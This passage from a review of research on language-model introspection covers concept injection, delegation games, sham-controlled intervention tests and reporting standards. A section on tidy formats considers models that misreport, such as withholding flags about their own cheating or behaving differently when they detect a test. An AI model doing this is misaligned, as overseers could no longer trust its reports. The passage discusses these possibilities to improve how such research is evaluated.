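An observer model can also predict another model's errors because both tend to fail on the same questions, which can hide any privileged access the other model has to itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared predictions of whether a model's answer was right, based either on that model's activations or on another model's, and also tested questions where the models differed. Even if the model's own activations give better predictions on those questions, the result needs checking, because a model that predicts itself unusually well may be just as good at predicting others.

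*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, accordingly treats privileged access as a hypothesis with evidence on both sides.

As with GPT-4o's reports about Macbeth's preferences, a model could also pass the observer test by relying on a stored description of itself. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares this to writing dialogue for Spider-Man. A model can have him praise justice in one scene and refuse to join a villain in another because both follow from its stored description of him.

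This would be good enough for predicting the model's behaviour, as long as the description and the behaviour stayed linked. It would be less useful for investigating a single decision, because the general description might not have influenced that decision.

### Testing confidence through behaviour

Models learn from human writing about doubt and self-knowledge, so they can sound introspective without having examined anything. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids relying on models' self-reports by borrowing a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult test.

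In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model receives a question and can answer it or pass it to a teammate. It has already seen how the teammate did on other questions, and its goal is to get as many right answers for the team as possible. If it can detect its own uncertainty, it should delegate the questions it would probably get wrong. Ackerman had identified these questions in an earlier test.

A model could also base its choice on signs of difficulty in the question. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures the link between two variables after removing what other variables explain. He controlled for variables including the question's topic, its length, and human ratings of its difficulty where they existed. For models that returned token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

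Many of the 17 models still delegated more often when their original answer had been wrong, but the partial correlation never exceeded .3. A model scores lower on this measure if its internal confidence is a poor guide to correctness, even if it uses that confidence well. When Ackerman used the entropy of the model's original answer probabilities instead of correctness, the partial correlation reached nearly .5 for the best model.

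The models used this information poorly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a team score higher than both its own score and its teammate's, and only on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows which answer it would give. The model sees a question from an earlier test, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing the original. Models often change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so Ackerman added a control in which they were told that their original response had been "lost in transmission" and asked to choose again. A model with perfect self-knowledge would change its answer every time it was told it was wrong. After Ackerman adjusted for changes in the control, the best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

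Models could do this by guessing, choosing implausible options or adding randomness, so Ackerman also tested for this. These strategies couldn't explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either of the two question sets he examined.

These games and the abstention experiments described earlier are evidence that some models act on an internal signal of uncertainty, but they don't show that a confidence field draws on the same signal. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices in the Delegate Game, but its explanations often contradicted each other. To test a confidence field, a researcher could collect the model's confidence in one conversation and its decision to delegate in another, then check whether it tends to delegate when its reported confidence is low.

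### Planting a thought

In all these tests, researchers have to infer the model's internal state. An intervention lets them set it themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic used a method called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations when it reads "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
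3. Explain to the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the concept's activations while the model reads and answers the question.
5. Count a success if the model detects an injected thought and names it correctly before the concept has influenced its text.

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 concepts. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, although this result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

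If a model reported 20% of injections and never gave a false alarm, its reports would be very informative, but the absence of a report would be weak evidence that there was no injection. If one conversation in ten had an injection, the probability of an injection in a conversation without a report would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

The timing matters because a model that keeps writing about bread could infer from its own text that something is wrong. Claude reported the injected thought before this could happen. Anthropic also tested several other explanations:

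- The injection might make the model say "yes" to anything. It didn't do so with unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no".
- The injection might make the model want to mention the concept, with a claimed detection as the easiest way to do so. When the prompt also let the model name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.
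- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random changes had to be much stronger before the model noticed any, and it then did so in only nine of 100 trials.

The explanation in the prompt mattered. When the researchers left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

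Even when a model genuinely detects an injected concept, it may invent other details in its response. For example, Claude described one injected concept as "overly intense", but the experiment can't show whether anything inside the model matched that description.

Studies of other models have found weaker or less specific effects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an injection raised the probability of "yes" to an introspective question by up to 39.1 percentage points. It barely affected questions with an obvious answer, but it shifted answers to confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 points. In some conditions, it shifted those answers more than the introspective ones. The effect on introspective questions might therefore come from a general disturbance that affects difficult questions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that results in open models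 depended heavily on the prompt, although some evidence of introspection remained after its controls.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that models can detect that a concept was injected without knowing which one, and that they often make up an answer when naming it. A form with one field for detection and another for the concept would therefore need a separate test for each field.

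### A test with stricter controls

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, the August 2026 study described in the first section, eight open models with up to about 15 billion parameters reported whether their computation had changed. The researcher altered activations at a layer around the middle of the network and compared each intervention with:

- a sham trial with no change;
- a random disturbance, which for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct affected the next-token probabilities about as much as the intervention did;
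- an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

None of the eight models reliably distinguished interventions from sham trials. The researcher tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct most intensively, and their combined AUROC across 11,216 pairs of trials was about .5007. The true value was probably no higher than .5015, which would be useless in practice. Tests of three models with other interventions, at six depths in the network, gave similar results.

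A null result could mean that the test is too insensitive. To check this, the researcher trained a version of Qwen to report such changes. When tested on changes it hadn't seen in training, it correctly identified all 100 interventions and all 100 sham trials. A linear probe of the ordinary models' activations also identified the interventions, with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. The information was therefore available inside both models, but their yes-or-no reports didn't reflect it.

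The confidence field did better in two models. Qwen's confidence had an AUROC of .647 (see the first section), and GLM-4-9B's confidence predicted whether its report was right with an AUROC of .587. Qwen's average confidence was .620 after an intervention and .858 in sham trials, a signal that was completely absent from its yes-or-no field. The result for GLM is less certain, since these two AUROCs were the highest among eight models and the analysis didn't correct for selecting them.

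These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.1 is a more capable model, and its success rate was measured at the layer and strength that worked best. It also had to detect a meaningful concept, while most of the changes in the open models had no clear meaning. A model might be able to detect that "bread" is out of place even if it can't detect that part of its network has been disturbed.

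A model may pass an intervention test only because the intervention pushed it towards certain words. Anthropic gives the example of a model stimulated to say "love". If the model then completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the report is true, but the model may not have recognised anything about its internal state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* calls this first-order leakage and distinguishes it from second-order access, in which one part of the computation reads the state of another and the report reflects what it read.

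The injection experiment makes leakage less likely because a tendency to say "bread" doesn't directly produce a claim to have detected an injected thought. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment didn't directly demonstrate that the model internally represents its own state. In the experiments on Gemma's confidence, changing activations changed the rating, but there is a similar question about how.

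### Problems that a tidy format can hide

A record may contain a valid number in every field and still have no evidential value.

The model may have copied the entry from earlier text. If its reasoning ends with "I'm about 60% sure", a later entry of 60 gives a reader no new information. As described earlier, a second model could reconstruct DeepSeek's confidence from its reasoning. To test for copying, a researcher can change the sentence to "90% sure" and see whether the entry changes too. Removing the earlier text tests whether the model can give a useful report without it.

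A model may also answer as a typical person would. It might report low confidence on a question because people find it hard, even if the model usually gets such questions right. In Ackerman's games, signs that people would find a question hard often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Several models delegated more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those questions. The best test cases are ones where the model differs from people, such as when Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o random preferences.

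Default entries are easier to detect. Mistral's valid reports indicated a change in its computation in 94.9% of intervention trials and 89.5% of sham trials. Taken at face value, this gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so a "yes" would raise a 10% probability of an intervention to only about 10.5%. In 967 of 1,184 intervention trials, models answered that they couldn't name the layer where a change had occurred. That may have been the most accurate answer available, but it leaves too few guesses to measure how well they could locate a change.

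Invalid reports can also distort a result. In one part of *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, models failed to produce a valid report in 14.4% of intervention trials and 11.1% of sham trials. Dropping the invalid reports leaves two groups that are no longer equivalent. Counting them as non-detections instead changed the small positive result for Qwen and Mistral into a negative one.

Finally, a model may have reason to misreport. Its training may have rewarded reassuring reports, or the report may affect whether it reaches a goal it learned in training. Suppose the model in the first example withholds three quarters of its correct flags but gives as many false alarms as before. It now flags 20 of the 100 problems and 90 of the other 900 answers. A flag raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 18%, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to 9%.

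An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal this. A model has little reason to misreport an injected thought about bread, so reporting it accurately doesn't show that the model would report its own cheating. Researchers need to measure the two rates again in cases where the report has consequences and they know the truth independently. Even those rates may not apply in real use, especially if the model can distinguish it from a test.

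### The comparison with human confabulation

People also give confident explanations that turn out to be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged the quality of identical stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but said they chose it for the quality of the fabric, and denied that position had affected them when asked. A model makes the same mistake when it chooses Jupiter because of its place in the list and cites the planet's rotation as the reason.

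In a study of whether memorised words influenced people's later answers, Nisbett and Wilson also had outside observers guess which words would have an effect. The guesses didn't correlate with the real effects but agreed closely with what the subjects believed had influenced them. This suggests that both groups relied on common ideas about what influences people, and that the subjects had no privileged access to the causes of their answers.

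The comparison is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it is fluent, but subjects and observers both did badly, so the study doesn't show what happens when reports are accurate. If a model and an observer were both right 90% of the time, the model's report would be useful even without privileged access. The human studies were also about the causes of past behaviour, and a person who can't explain a choice may still know how confident they are in it. Song and colleagues point out that linguists have long relied on people's judgments of whether sentences are grammatical, even though introspection is sometimes unreliable.

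The causes of the errors may differ too. A language model is trained on many human explanations and may imitate them. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that models learn mostly from text by other authors, where "I" refers to somebody else. There is therefore no obvious reason for a model that can detect its own internal states to use that information when it writes as an assistant.

Another Anthropic experiment shows why calling a whole report "confabulated" can be misleading. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the word, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. The reason was false, but the claim of intention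 depended on an internal state the researchers had planted. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have a similar effect.

Researchers can insert a specific thought into an open model and then ask the model about it, which they can't do with a person. They can also run the same model repeatedly on the same input. Together, these methods let them measure how reliable each kind of report is without assuming that models and people fail in the same way.

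### What to publish with the reports

A reader can only assess the evidential value of a set of reports if the study also provides:

- the complete form and prompt, including any text the model had already written, and Kim and Kang's checklist items if the study uses token scores;
- how the researchers determined the truth for each field, and whether the model could have known or guessed it from the text;
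- how often the model gave each entry when it was true and when it was false, with the number of cases;
- the results of always giving the most common entry, and of another model with the same text and training data;
- results from sham trials and irrelevant changes, if the study uses interventions;
- evidence that the test can detect an accurate report, such as results from a model trained to give one;
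- the number of missing or invalid records in each condition, and how counting them differently changes the result;
- whether the report had any consequences for the model during the test.
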